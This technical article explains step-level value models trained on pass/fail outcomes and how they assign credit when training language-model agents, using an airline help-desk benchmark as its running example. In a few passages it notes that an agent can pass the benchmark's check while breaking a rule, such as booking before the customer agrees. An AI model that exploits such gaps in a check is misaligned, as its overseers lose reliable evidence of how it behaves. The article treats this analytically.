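# Step-level value models trained on task success, and their use in training language-model agents

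## Agents, steps and the single success signal

A step-level value model is a learned critic that predicts the probability that a language-model agent will succeed at a task, given the record of its work so far and sometimes a possible next action. Researchers fit these models to records of past attempts, each marked only as a success or a failure. They then use the predictions to train the agent, either by giving some of its actions more credit than others or by selecting actions for it to imitate.

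A language-model agent is a large language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as calling a tool, clicking on a web page or writing to a person, and reading the result before it acts again. Reinforcement learning, a common way to improve such an agent, has it attempt many tasks and makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. In most agent tasks, the reward is a single number given at the end of the attempt, and attempts can be long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, puts them at ten to more than a hundred steps and cites one software-engineering setup that averages about 64 steps and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). Working out which of those steps caused the outcome is called the credit assignment problem, and a step-level value model is one way to address it.

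### Changing a flight

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an airline help desk, which shows the problem on a small scale. The agent has thirteen tools, most of which read or change a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. It also has a written set of airline rules, and it talks to a customer played by another language model. It can take at most 30 actions.

Suppose a customer holds a basic economy ticket and wants a different flight. The rules forbid changing flights on this ticket but allow cancelling it within 24 hours of booking and in a few other cases. So the agent has to turn down the request as worded and offer to cancel and rebook. A sound attempt might take about a dozen steps: ask for the customer's ID, look up the customer, look up the reservation, explain the rule and make the offer, search direct flights, search flights with one stop, present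 the options, list the details and wait for a yes, cancel, book, and confirm.

The booking software does not enforce the rule, so if the agent calls the flight-change tool at step four, the database records a change that should not exist. The agent can still fail the task even if it is courteous and accurate for the next eight steps.

At the end, a program compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have left, and searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed. Each check gives 1 or 0, and the reward is their product, which does not single out step four. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) describes how the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, scores airline tasks in the same way. The March 2026 release of τ²-bench changed some tasks without renaming them, so *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) compares results only within one release.

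Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass while breaking a rule, for instance by acting before the customer has agreed. "Success" therefore means passing the check, and a model trained on the check's results predicts whether the agent will pass.

A *step* is one exchange in which the agent writes an action, either a tool call or a message, and the environment returns the tool's output or the customer's reply. Some papers call this a turn. An action may be hundreds of tokens long, including reasoning, but it counts as one action because the environment responds only when it is complete. A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt, from the instruction to the final 1 or 0. A *prefix* is the trajectory up to a given step, and it serves as the state the agent acts from. The *policy* is the language model viewed as a way of choosing actions, and π(a | h) is the probability that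 it writes action a after prefix h.

A prefix contains only part of the state of the world. The agent does not see the customer's instructions or most of the database, and two different tasks can look identical for the first few steps. Any prediction from a prefix therefore averages over the situations consistent with it.

### Values as probabilities of success

Let R be the final reward. Reinforcement learning uses three quantities to describe how good a position or an action is:

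- The state value V(h) is the expected reward from prefix h if the policy carries on from there.
- The action value Q(h, a) is the expected reward if the agent takes action a at h and the policy carries on afterwards.
- The advantage A(h, a) = Q(h, a) − V(h) is how much better the action is than the policy's average action from the same prefix.

When R can only be 1 or 0, and no other reward comes along the way, the expectation collapses into a probability:

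V(h) = 1 · P(R = 1 | h) + 0 · P(R = 0 | h) = P(success | h)

The same holds for Q, which is also conditioned on the action. A success rate is therefore a value. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best model in Yao and colleagues' 2024 tests, succeeded in 35.2% of airline attempts, so its V at the start of a task averaged about 0.35 across the 50 tasks.

This reading also requires that later rewards not be discounted. Reinforcement learning often multiplies a reward by a factor γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.95, a guaranteed success ten steps away would be worth about 0.60, so V would depend on both the chance of success and the number of steps needed to reach it. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models after pretraining, notes that practitioners normally set γ to 1, which removes the discount.

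As a made-up example, suppose the agent has just read that the ticket is basic economy. In 30% of attempts from this prefix, the policy calls the flight-change tool at once, and none of those attempts succeed. In the other 70%, it explains the rule and offers to cancel and rebook, and 60% of those attempts succeed. Then Q is 0 for the tool call and 0.6 for the offer, and V is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The advantage, Q − V, is −0.42 for the tool call and +0.18 for the offer.

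These numbers depend on the policy as well as the task. If training removes the bad call, V at this prefix rises to 0.6 and the advantage of the offer falls to zero, even though the offer and the customer are the same. If the agent also gets better at rebooking, the Q of the offer rises too. A critic therefore estimates values for the version of the agent whose attempts it was fitted to.

### Scoring the action or scoring the position

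An action does not fix what happens next. The customer may accept the offer or argue, and a flight search may return six options or none. Q of an action is therefore the average V of the prefixes it can lead to, weighted by how likely each one is:

Q(h, a) = Σ P(o | h, a) · V(h, a, o), summed over the environment's possible answers o

If the customer accepts the offer 75% of the time, leading to a prefix with value 0.7, and hesitates the other 25%, leading to a prefix with value 0.3, then Q = 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6, as above.

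When a model writes text with no environment, such as a mathematical solution, the average has only one term, because the next prefix is always the old one plus the new text. Q of a step therefore equals V of the prefix it produces. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) contrasts this with agents, whose actions have uncertain effects on an outside world. In τ-bench, the database software is deterministic, but the simulated customer's replies can vary. The agent also can't be sure what a database search will return, because it has not seen the database.

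Critic designs differ in what they score. Choudhury's critic scores a prefix and an action together to estimate Q, so it can compare several candidate actions before the agent commits to one. SCALE, the critic in *From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026), scores only prefixes to estimate V. The credit for an action comes from the change in predicted success between the prefix before it and the prefix after it.

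That change depends partly on luck. In the example, V is 0.42 before the offer. If the customer accepts, the change is +0.28; if the customer hesitates, it is −0.12. The average is +0.18, which equals the advantage, but a single attempt yields only one of the two changes. A prefix-only critic also cannot score an action until the environment has responded, so it cannot rank untried actions. Its prediction task is easier, though, because its input includes the customer's reply, which a critic of prefix and action has to predict.

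### PPO and GRPO

The two most common training algorithms for these agents both compute the change to the model's weights that would make an action more likely, then multiply it by a score for how good the action was. The action becomes more likely if the score is positive and less likely if it is negative. The algorithms differ in where the score comes from.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) gets its value estimates from a critic, usually another copy of the language model with an output layer that estimates V at each token. After a batch of attempts, PPO compares the outcomes with the critic's predictions and turns the differences into advantages, typically by generalised advantage estimation, which blends prediction errors over several steps. PPO also limits how far one batch can move the policy. For example, it may stop raising an action's probability once the action is 1.2 times as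 likely as when the agent took it, with a matching limit on decreases. The critic trains alongside the policy, usually by squared error against the rewards that followed. On a task with a 0/1 reward, a standard PPO critic therefore already estimates a probability of success, but it isn't trained with binary cross-entropy. Lambert identifies two drawbacks of the critic. It requires memory for an extra model, and learning a value function from a language model is difficult, with no settled good practice among researchers.

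Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the critic. The agent makes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt i gets the score

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

With eight attempts and two successes, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Every token of a successful attempt then gets about +1.73, and every token of a failed one gets about −0.58. The group mean estimates V at the first prefix, and GRPO makes no estimate at any later prefix. *TrajEvolve* (2026) says such methods "assign uniform credit to all steps". In Zhang's example, dozens of correct actions get the same penalty as the one wrong tool call that came before them at step three. If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the group contributes nothing. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (2026) lists this collapse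 among the reasons for recent extensions of GRPO.

Uniform credit is crude but still useful. A tool call that ruins bookings appears more often in failed attempts than in successful ones, so over enough attempts training will make that call less likely, while the credit and blame given to the careful steps around it will roughly cancel out. Lambert lists the reward of the whole attempt, Q and the advantage as alternative scores in the same formula. With exact values, they give the same update on average and differ only in noise. The advantage has the least noise in theory, if it can be computed accurately. A critic is therefore useful mostly for reducing the number of attempts the agent needs, and only if its estimates are accurate. A bad critic replaces noise with errors that, unlike the noise, do not average out over more attempts.

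### Three kinds of reward model

Critics of this sort are easy to confuse with two other models that score text for training.

An outcome reward model predicts whether a finished answer is correct. In the original design, which Lambert describes, the model trains on answers that a checker has marked right or wrong. Every token in an answer gets that answer's mark as its label, and the model learns to predict these labels with a binary cross-entropy loss. People mostly use these models to score or rerank complete answers.

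A process reward model, in the original sense, predicts whether each step is sound. Human annotators mark every step of a worked solution as correct, neutral or incorrect. Each mark applies to the step itself, and Lambert points out that it need not show whether the solution is heading toward a correct answer.

A value model predicts how much reward a given policy will collect from a given point onward. Its labels come from outcomes, so no one has to judge the individual steps. Because the outcomes depend on the policy, the labels change as the policy changes.

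In the help desk example, a step's soundness and its value can differ widely. After the forbidden flight change, a clear and accurate summary for the customer is a correct step, but its value is close to zero because the attempt can no longer succeed. A search on the wrong date is a mistake, but it barely lowers the value if the agent usually notices and searches again. Booking without waiting for the customer's confirmation breaks the rules, but a value model could still score it near 1 because the checker does not test for this violation.

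Papers do not use these names consistently. Choudhury calls his critic an agent process reward model, but it is a value model trained with binary cross-entropy, and its label for each action is the average outcome of the attempts that passed through that action. SCALE's critic has two outputs, an ordinary return estimate fitted by squared error and a success probability fitted by binary cross-entropy. A step-level value model, in the sense used here, is trained with the loss of an outcome reward model, and its output has the meaning of a value function. Lambert remarks that outcome reward models and value functions are similar when there is no discounting. The remaining differences are the choice of loss and whether fresh attempts by the current policy keep the labels up to date.

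### The benchmarks

Experiments with these methods use several shared test beds, which differ in what the agent does and what counts as success.

- ALFWorld is a text game of household chores, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet; Choudhury's setup allows 30 steps, with 3,257 games for training.
- WebShop is a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a written request; a score measures the fit, and only a full score is a success.
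- WebArena-Lite is a smaller, cleaned-up selection of tasks from WebArena, which runs working copies of sites such as a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service.
- BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, tests whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments; version 3 has a multi-turn part, which *MUA-RL* (2025) uses as a test of tool use.
- AppWorld is a simulated set of everyday apps that the agent operates by writing code, with tests on the final state of the apps.
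- BrowseComp-Plus, by Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), asks 830 hard-to-research questions over a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, and a language model judges whether the final answer matches the known one.

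## Why binary cross-entropy yields a probability of success

The simplest way to label a critic's training data is to give every prefix of an attempt the attempt's final result, 1 for success or 0 for failure. The critic still learns to output a probability of success, such as 0.7, because the loss at a prefix is lowest when the prediction equals the average label there, which is the fraction of attempts with that prefix that succeeded.

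### Seven successes in ten visits

For a predicted probability p and a label y, binary cross-entropy is

L(p, y) = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

with natural logarithms. A success costs −log p and a failure costs −log(1 − p). A prediction of 0.99 therefore costs 0.01 if the attempt succeeds and 4.6 if it fails.

Suppose ten attempts pass through the same prefix and seven of them succeed. The critic has the same input each time, so it must give all ten the same prediction. Its average loss is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which comes to 0.693 at p = 0.5, 0.765 at p = 0.9 and 0.611 at p = 0.7. Setting the derivative to zero confirms that 0.7 is the minimum:

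−0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p) = 0, so p = 0.7

The same algebra works for any true success probability μ. Predicting p instead of μ raises the expected loss by μ log(μ/p) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − p)). This increase is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two probabilities, which is zero when p = μ and positive otherwise.

In practice the network outputs an unbounded number z, the logit, and a sigmoid function converts it to p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The slope of the loss with respect to p is (p − y)/(p(1 − p)), and the slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). Their product is simply

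dL/dz = p − y

If the critic starts at 0.5, each of the seven successes contributes −0.5 to the gradient and each of the three failures contributes +0.5. The total is −2, so gradient descent raises the logit. At 0.7, seven contributions of −0.3 cancel three of +0.7, so the logit does not change.

Long prefixes almost never repeat word for word, so a critic rarely sees the same input ten times and has to generalise across similar ones. Ten customers with different names and the same kind of ticket can stand in for ten repeats of one input, provided that the network treats their prefixes alike. If it also treats prefixes alike when they differ in ways that affect success, it predicts their average success rate.

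### Conditions for the result

*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal proof for language models that solve mathematics problems, where the aim is to stop a solution early if its chance of ending correctly falls too low. The proof assumes that the only reward is an undiscounted 0 or 1 at the end, and that the training attempts are sampled from the same policy whose success the critic is to predict. It also assumes that some setting of the critic's weights gives the true probability of success at every prefix (realisability). The proof then minimises the expected loss separately at each unfinished prefix, and the minimiser is P(success | prefix).

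Realisability is the hardest condition to check. Davidov and colleagues use a two-layer critic network with roughly 10,000 parameters that reads the language model's internal activations. If those activations lack the relevant information, no choice of weights can supply it. The proof also concerns the exact minimum of the expected loss, which training on a finite set of attempts only approximates. Davidov and colleagues found some miscalibration in every combination of model and dataset they tried, both in predictions made before the first word and in those made at the moment of stopping. They corrected it with a separately fitted monotone curve before estimating rewards.

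The condition on the policy matters just as much for agents. In the flight-change example, a critic fitted perfectly to the old attempts would still predict 0.42 after training the agent had raised its true probability of success to 0.6.

### Averaged, discounted and rescaled labels

Averaged labels such as Choudhury's lead to the same minimum because binary cross-entropy is linear in the label y. A single soft label of 0.7 gives exactly the same loss and gradient as averaging over seven labels of 1 and three of 0. More generally, *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any random label between 0 and 1, the prediction with the lowest expected loss is the label's mean.

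Averaging does change the relative weights of actions. If each action enters the dataset once, an action that the agent tried once counts as much as one it tried ten times, although the label from a single try is far noisier. Even a perfect prediction has a loss of 0.611 when the label is 0.7, so a high loss may reflect uncertain outcomes rather than a poor critic.

The minimiser is the mean of the critic's training labels, so it is a success probability only if the labels are 1 for success and 0 for failure. With discounting, the labels also depend on how many steps success takes. Suppose one action leads to success 60% of the time, five steps later, and another leads to success 70% of the time, twelve steps later. With γ = 0.95, the average labels are 0.6 × 0.95⁵ = 0.46 and 0.7 × 0.95¹² = 0.38. The critic therefore scores the first action higher, although it is less likely to succeed. A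 developer may want this ranking if each step takes a lot of time or compute.

Choudhury's formula for the labels includes a discount factor, γ, and he then normalises the labels to between 0 and 1. With γ = 1 and a 0/1 reward, the labels are already in that range. With a smaller γ, they are scaled scores. Multiplying the labels by a positive number and adding a constant preserves the order of actions, but if the largest label is 0.8 and the developer divides every label by it, an action with a 60% chance of success gets a label of 0.75.

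In another of Choudhury's experiments, the label is half the action's value plus half its advantage under an older reference policy. An action with a value of 0.1 and a reference advantage of −0.3 would get −0.1 before normalisation. Cross-entropy has no minimum for such a label, because the gradient p + 0.1 is always positive and training would keep lowering the logit without limit. The normalised mixture made policy training steadier when there were only 10,000 attempts to learn from, even though the resulting score is not a probability of success.

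Labels can also contain the critic's own earlier predictions. PPO implementations often build targets this way, called bootstrapping, to reduce noise. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) compared bootstrapped targets with the final outcome on mathematics problems, using squared error for both. The critic soon accounted for nearly all the variation in the bootstrapped targets, yet policy training remained unstable. Policy training was steadier and faster when the critic was trained on the final outcome, which is an unbiased sample of the true value.

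### Squared error has the same target

The usual PPO critic minimises the squared error (p − y)². The expected value of this loss is (p − μ)² + μ(1 − μ), which is also lowest at p = μ, and Davidov and colleagues prove the matching result for squared error. With unlimited data and a flexible enough critic, the two losses therefore give the same prediction. They differ in how the critic's predictions change during training and in which errors they penalise lightly.

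If a sigmoid produces the prediction p, the gradient with respect to the logit is p − y for cross-entropy and 2(p − y)p(1 − p) for squared error. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when p is near 0 or 1. Suppose the critic scores a prefix at 0.01 because the old policy always failed there, but an improved policy now succeeds. The cross-entropy gradient is −0.99, while the squared-error gradient is about −0.02, roughly fifty times smaller in magnitude. A critic trained with squared error and a sigmoid can therefore be slow to correct a confident mistake.

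Most PPO critics avoid this problem by using a linear output instead of a sigmoid. The gradient does not vanish, but predictions can fall below 0 or rise above 1. Qi and colleagues traced one source of instability to these out-of-range predictions. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems it could already solve, a setting chosen to expose the policy to critic error. With a linear critic, predictions left the possible range and training became unstable. When they passed the output through a scaled arctangent that kept it between 0 and 1, the training reward approached its maximum. Removing the bound also hurt results in a larger run with about 40,000 problems. All of these critics used squared error, so a developer can benefit from bounded predictions without changing the loss.

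The two losses also correspond to different noise models. Cross-entropy corresponds to the likelihood of a coin flip, whose variance μ(1 − μ) shrinks near 0 and 1, while squared error corresponds to Gaussian noise of constant size. Predicting 0.05 when the truth is 0.01 and predicting 0.54 when the truth is 0.50 are equally bad under squared error. Under cross-entropy, the extra loss is 0.025 in the first case and 0.003 in the second. The larger penalty makes sense statistically because outcomes vary little when success is very unlikely, so a gap of four percentage points is easier to detect there.

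Ayoub and colleagues prove a theorem about how this difference affects decisions. They consider one-step choices, where a learner fits a reward model to n recorded examples and then takes the action with the highest predicted reward. With cross-entropy, the shortfall from the best policy shrinks roughly as √((1 − v*)/n) + 1/n, where v* is the best policy's average reward. If v* is very close to 1, the shortfall falls in proportion to 1/n. They also construct problems of this kind in which squared error has at least an 18% chance of leaving an average prediction error of order 1/√n, which is much larger than 1/n when n is large. For an agent whose best available policy succeeds half the time, the theorem gives no faster rate than the usual 1/√n. Their experiments cover only a simulated pendulum with a linear value function.

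Direct evidence from language models is less encouraging. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained critics that differed only in their loss, using one fixed policy on mathematics problems. They estimated the true value at several points in each solution by sampling continuations, then checked whether the critics predicted the direction of change from one point to the next. Critics trained with squared error were right 50.5% of the time and those trained with cross-entropy 50.7%, with heavily overlapping confidence intervals, while guessing would give about 50%. Changes in value may be easier to detect in agent tasks, where each step brings new information from the environment, than in mathematical solutions. Still, the experiment gives no reason to expect that changing the loss alone would fix credit assignment.

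Wang and colleagues obtained a small improvement, to 52.7%, by keeping cross-entropy and changing the critic's form. The idea comes from Bayes' rule. If a is the next piece of text, then

logit V(after a) − logit V(before a) = log [P(a | success) / P(a | failure)]

where logit V is the log-odds, log(V/(1 − V)), and both probabilities on the right are also conditioned on the current prefix. In the flight-change example, every successful attempt contained the offer to cancel and rebook, while 48% of failed attempts contained it. The ratio is about 2.07, which raises the odds of success from 0.42/0.58 = 0.72 to 1.5, or a probability of 0.6. Their critic outputs one increment per token, adds up the increments and applies a sigmoid to the sum. Cross-entropy still trains every reconstructed probability against the final outcome.

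### Classification in deep reinforcement learning

Cross-entropy critics have been used for longer outside language models. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother and colleagues, 2024) trained value functions by classification on Atari games, chess, robotic manipulation and the word game Wordle. In a histogram method of this type, the developer divides the range of possible returns into bins, the network predicts a probability for each bin, and the mean of the resulting distribution is the value. Wang and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that classification can improve value learning.

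If every label is a final return of 0 or 1, two bins are enough, and the categorical loss becomes binary cross-entropy. The predicted mean is then the probability in the upper bin, which is the predicted probability of success. In a game with many possible scores, the histogram can represent uncertainty that a single number cannot, so gains from the categorical loss in such games need not carry over to an agent with a pass-or-fail check. Ayoub and colleagues add that simple binning can bias the mean, because it makes different returns in the same bin indistinguishable. This bias doesn't arise with one bin for failure and one for success, since all returns in each bin are the same.

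### Learning from pairs of actions

Policy training often needs only to know which of two actions is better. The Bradley–Terry loss, the standard loss for learning from human preferences, trains for this directly. If a₁ is the preferred action and σ is the sigmoid, the loss is

−log σ(Q(h, a₁) − Q(h, a₂))

The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to every score at a prefix does not change the result. The scores therefore cannot show whether both actions are promising or both are hopeless.

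The difference between two actions' scores can still carry some information about their probabilities of success. Suppose the developer runs each action once and keeps the pair only if exactly one attempt succeeds. If the actions have success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the better one is the one that succeeded in 0.42/(0.42 + 0.12) = 78% of the kept pairs. The loss is lowest when the score difference equals the difference in log-odds, here about 1.25. Choudhury instead averages the outcomes for each action and keeps a pair when the averages differ by at least a set margin, which records which action did better but not by how much.

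He compared the pairwise loss with cross-entropy on ALFWorld, using critics trained on 70,000 attempts. The resulting policies had similar success rates throughout training. This surprised him, since comparing two actions seems easier than scoring one on an absolute scale. He suggests that the pairwise critic had less data. A pair requires two actions from the same state, so pairwise training discards every state the agent visited only once, and few states recur. If this explanation is right, the pairwise critic might learn more from each example but lose that advantage by having fewer examples. Training both critics on equal amounts of data would separate the two effects. The shortage would be worse in open-ended tasks, where exact repeats are rarer than in a text game, unless the developer sampled several actions from each state.

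Adding a ranking term to cross-entropy is a possible compromise. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), a study of written reasoning, tested a term that penalised the critic for ranking prefixes of the same solution in the wrong order. The combined loss scored within 0.01 of plain cross-entropy on a measure of how well the critic picked out important steps, and none of sixteen further comparisons showed a clear difference. However, the study compared prefixes from different points in one solution, not alternative actions from the same point.

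### A bias from dividing by trajectory length

The choice of loss determines what the critic learns only if every visit to a prefix has equal weight. Because long trajectories contain more steps, developers often average the loss within each trajectory before averaging across trajectories. Each step of a T-step trajectory then has weight 1/T, so visits to the same prefix can have different weights.

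Consider a prefix from which half of all attempts succeed. Successful attempts last 10 steps in total and failed ones last 30. A visit that ends in success has weight 1/10 and a visit that ends in failure has weight 1/30. The weighted loss is lowest at the weighted average of the labels:

p = (0.5 × 1/10) / (0.5 × 1/10 + 0.5 × 1/30) = 0.75

Neither more data nor a larger critic will correct this error, because the weighted loss is minimized at 0.75. Squared error with the same weighting is minimized at the same value. In general, the weighting multiplies the odds of success by the ratio of the average 1/T among successes to the average 1/T among failures. Here that ratio is 3, so a true probability of 0.1 becomes 0.25 and one of 0.9 becomes 0.96.

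The critic would still rank actions correctly if the factor were the same everywhere, but it can vary. An action whose failures take many steps can then rank above a better action whose failures end sooner. Suppose a second action succeeds 60% of the time, and all attempts that take it last 10 steps, whether they succeed or fail. The critic learns the correct value of 0.6 for this action and ranks it below the first action, which has a true value of 0.5 but a learned value of 0.75.

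Liu and colleagues' published loss for SCALE has this form. Inside the average over trajectories, the factor 1/T multiplies both the squared error for the return and the cross-entropy for success. If their code follows the formula, both outputs have this bias wherever successful and failed trajectories differ in length.

They probably do differ in many agent tasks, because an agent that cannot find a solution may keep trying until it reaches the step limit. Choudhury's results on ALFWorld fit this pattern. As his policy's success rate rose from 64.9% to 88.1%, the average attempt shortened from 14.9 actions to 12.7. Davidov and colleagues cite findings that incorrect solutions also tend to be longer in mathematical reasoning. The bias reverses in tasks where a mistake, such as buying the wrong product, ends the attempt at once.

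Dividing by length can still help when the critic is weak. Suppose half the attempts at a task succeed in 10 steps and half fail in 30. Without the division, three-quarters of the training prefixes come from failures, so a critic that cannot tell any prefixes apart would predict 0.25 everywhere, including at the start, where the correct value is 0.5. With the division, it would predict 0.5. A critic that can distinguish prefixes does not need this correction, and the division introduces an error into its predictions.

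A safer rule is to let a step's weight depend on the prefix but never on what happens afterwards. Weighting by step number follows this rule, since successes and failures that share a prefix get the same weight. Davidov and colleagues sum the loss over all positions. Wang and colleagues divide by the total number of positions in the batch, so every position in that batch gets the same weight. With many trajectories per batch, the outcome of any one hardly affects the divisor, but with a single trajectory per batch, the divisor is T again.

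Selecting training attempts by outcome breaks the rule in the same way. If a developer discards half of the failed attempts to balance the dataset, the odds of success double at every prefix, and a true probability of 0.5 becomes 0.67. This distortion is easier to undo because the developer knows the factor and can halve the predicted odds.

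## Collecting labels and building the critic

To fit a critic, a developer must first turn finished attempts into labels. The method that takes the least compute copies each attempt's final result to all of its steps, which requires no further runs. Other methods take more compute because they restart the agent from the middle of an attempt, sometimes many times, to measure how often it succeeds from there.

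### Labels from existing attempts

*HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) copies outcomes in this way. Its agent plays a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. A language model picks subgoals, such as collecting wood, and a small neural network carries them out. A separate estimator predicts from the current observation whether the small network will reach a given subgoal. Every observation in a run is labelled 1 if the run reached the subgoal and 0 if it did not, and the estimator is trained on these labels with binary cross-entropy. The label does not depend on how long the run took, even though the agent's own reward is discounted.

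A copied label is right on average but very noisy. If the true probability of success is 0.6, the label is still 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.49. The critic can average out this noise over many similar prefixes, but all the steps of an attempt share one outcome, so 1,000 twelve-step attempts give 12,000 labelled prefixes and only 1,000 independent outcomes. A large critic can fit such data by recognising a task from an incidental detail, such as the customer's name, and memorising how attempts at that task ended.

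Choudhury's method gives less noisy labels by averaging over attempts that share the same prefix and action. With n such attempts, the standard deviation falls by a factor of √n, so ten attempts reduce it from 0.49 to about 0.15. The developer has to run each task several times, and most of the benefit comes early in the task, before the attempts diverge.

Averaging the outcomes lets the developer compare two actions directly and discard comparisons that rest on too few attempts, though it adds no information beyond what they contain separately.

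### Fresh continuations and tree search

To estimate the value of one prefix more precisely, a developer can restore the environment to that point, let the policy finish the task K times, and use the fraction of successes as the label. With K = 16, the standard error is at most 0.125. This requires an environment that can return to an earlier state. For τ-bench's airline tasks, a copy of the database and the saved conversation are enough, but a developer can't return a live website to its state before the agent placed an order.

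The number of extra steps rises quickly with the length of the attempt. Running sixteen continuations from each of the eleven intermediate prefixes of a twelve-step attempt takes 16 × (11 + 10 + … + 1) = 1,056 further steps, as many as 88 full attempts. For a 64-step software task, the same procedure takes as many steps as 504 full attempts.

A fixed K also wastes runs on easy cases, since a few continuations are enough to show that a prefix will rarely lead to success. *From Static to Dynamic* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2025) starts with six continuations per prefix and adds more, up to 32, while the estimate remains uncertain. On mathematics problems, it used about 7 continuations for prefixes with estimated values below 0.2 or above 0.8 and 20 for those between 0.4 and 0.6, whereas earlier methods used 16 for every prefix.

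The method sorts continuations into clusters by length and by the model's confidence in its text, then keeps sampling while any cluster looks uncertain. The final label is the average of the clusters' success rates, weighted by their number of samples. This equals the overall fraction of successes, so the clusters affect only when sampling stops.

Stopping early biases the labels slightly, because a chance run of failures can end the sampling. For example, a simplified rule might stop after six continuations if they all agree and otherwise go on to 20. If the true probability of success is 0.2, the first six all fail 26% of the time, and the average label is 0.16. Sampling a fixed number K of continuations avoids this bias.

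Ma and colleagues place this sampling inside a tree search, which chooses where to branch next. Each candidate branch gets the score

(1 − w) × value + w × exploration bonus

The value rises with the estimated success rate and falls with the length of the continuation. The bonus is larger for branches with few visits. The weight w shrinks as the search proceeds, so the search tries many directions at first and later concentrates on promising ones. The search produces a dataset of about 200,000 solution attempts, and the critic is trained on the success fractions with binary cross-entropy. A search like this can find successes on tasks where nearly all ordinary attempts would fail, which would leave the critic's training data with few successes to compare with failures.

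In this method, each label still comes from the policy's own continuations, so the label estimates V. A search that labels a prefix with the average result of all the continuations it tried from there would overstate V, because it tries good branches more often than the policy does. In the flight-change example, such a search would soon stop trying the forbidden call and would label the prefix about 0.6 instead of the policy's 0.42.

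### One success in eight is a different target

Some developers run K continuations and then set the label to 1 if at least one succeeds. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, call this hard estimation, and call the fraction of successes soft estimation. If each continuation succeeds independently with probability p, the average hard label is

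1 − (1 − p)^K

If each try succeeds with probability p = 0.2, the probability that at least one of K = 8 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸ = 0.83. A critic trained on hard labels with binary cross-entropy learns this probability.

| True success probability | Average soft label, K = 8 | Average hard label, K = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.987 |
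| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.999 |

On average, hard labels rank prefixes correctly, but they give good prefixes similar values. In the flight-change example, offering to rebook raises the chance of success from 0.42 to 0.60, but the average hard label rises by only 0.012, which a critic could easily miss. Inverting the formula does not solve this, because it magnifies the critic's errors. For example, predictions of 0.98 and 0.99 correspond to success probabilities of 0.39 and 0.44. Increasing K makes the problem worse because more labels become 1.

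Hard labels make more sense for a process reward model in the original sense, which judges whether a step is correct. If any continuation reaches the right answer, the step probably did not ruin the solution. Xie and colleagues compared hard labels with human judgements of steps in mathematical solutions and found that the two agreed 61–67% of the time, depending on which model wrote the continuations.

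They describe two kinds of error. A wrong step gets a 1 when the model later notices and corrects it, and a correct step gets a 0 when every continuation from it goes wrong. To reduce the first kind, they use a language model to find successful continuations that explicitly correct the step, and count those as failures. This raised agreement to 67–71%.

For a value model, that correction would introduce an error, because the value stays high after a mistake that the agent usually repairs. Their second remedy, which replaces a label with the critic's own prediction when the two differ by more than a threshold, carries a similar risk. It can clean up judgements of correctness, but if applied to final outcomes, it would overwrite surprising successes and failures, which are the evidence needed to correct the critic's mistaken estimates.

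A developer can also ask a judge directly whether each step is sound. In *ToolComp*, Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025) had people mark and correct the steps of agents that used search, calculators and other tools. For the training data, they used a strong language model instead of human annotators. Reward models trained on these step labels picked a correct attempt more often than models trained on outcomes, by 19% for attempts from a base model and 11% for attempts from a fine-tuned one. This labelling needs no restarts, but the score reflects whether a step looks reasonable to the judge, not how often a particular agent will succeed.

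### Labels built from the critic's predictions

Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, avoid restarts by using the critic's own predictions for later steps as part of the label. Their critic has the same name as Choudhury's but is trained with squared error. They compute the labels using generalised advantage estimation with λ = 0.95, where λ sets how much the final outcome counts. Five steps before the end, with no discounting, the outcome has a weight of about 0.77 and the critic's predictions make up the rest. With λ = 1, each label would be the outcome itself.

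They also add a second term to the loss. Let M be the critic's score for a prefix and action, and Q̂ the label. For step t, the loss is

½(Mₜ − Q̂ₜ)² + β[(Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁) − (Q̂ₜ − Q̂ₜ₋₁)]²

The first term fits the value of each action, which Xi and colleagues call promise. The second, with β = 1 in their experiments, fits the change in value from one action to the next, which they call progress. If eₜ is the critic's error at step t, the second term is β(eₜ − eₜ₋₁)². An error of +0.1 at both steps adds nothing to this term, but an error of +0.1 followed by −0.1 adds 0.04, eight times what either error adds to the first term. Training therefore strongly favors getting changes right, even if the overall level is somewhat less accurate.

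The progress term would not work well if each step's label were copied from the attempt's final outcome. Every step of an attempt would have the same label, so the target change between steps would always be zero, and the term would push the critic towards predicting the same value throughout the attempt.

The derivation also assumes that the value of a prefix equals the Q value of the action that led to it. This assumption fails at the airline desk, where the customer's reply also changes the value. The difference between consecutive Q values would credit the next action with the effect of that reply.

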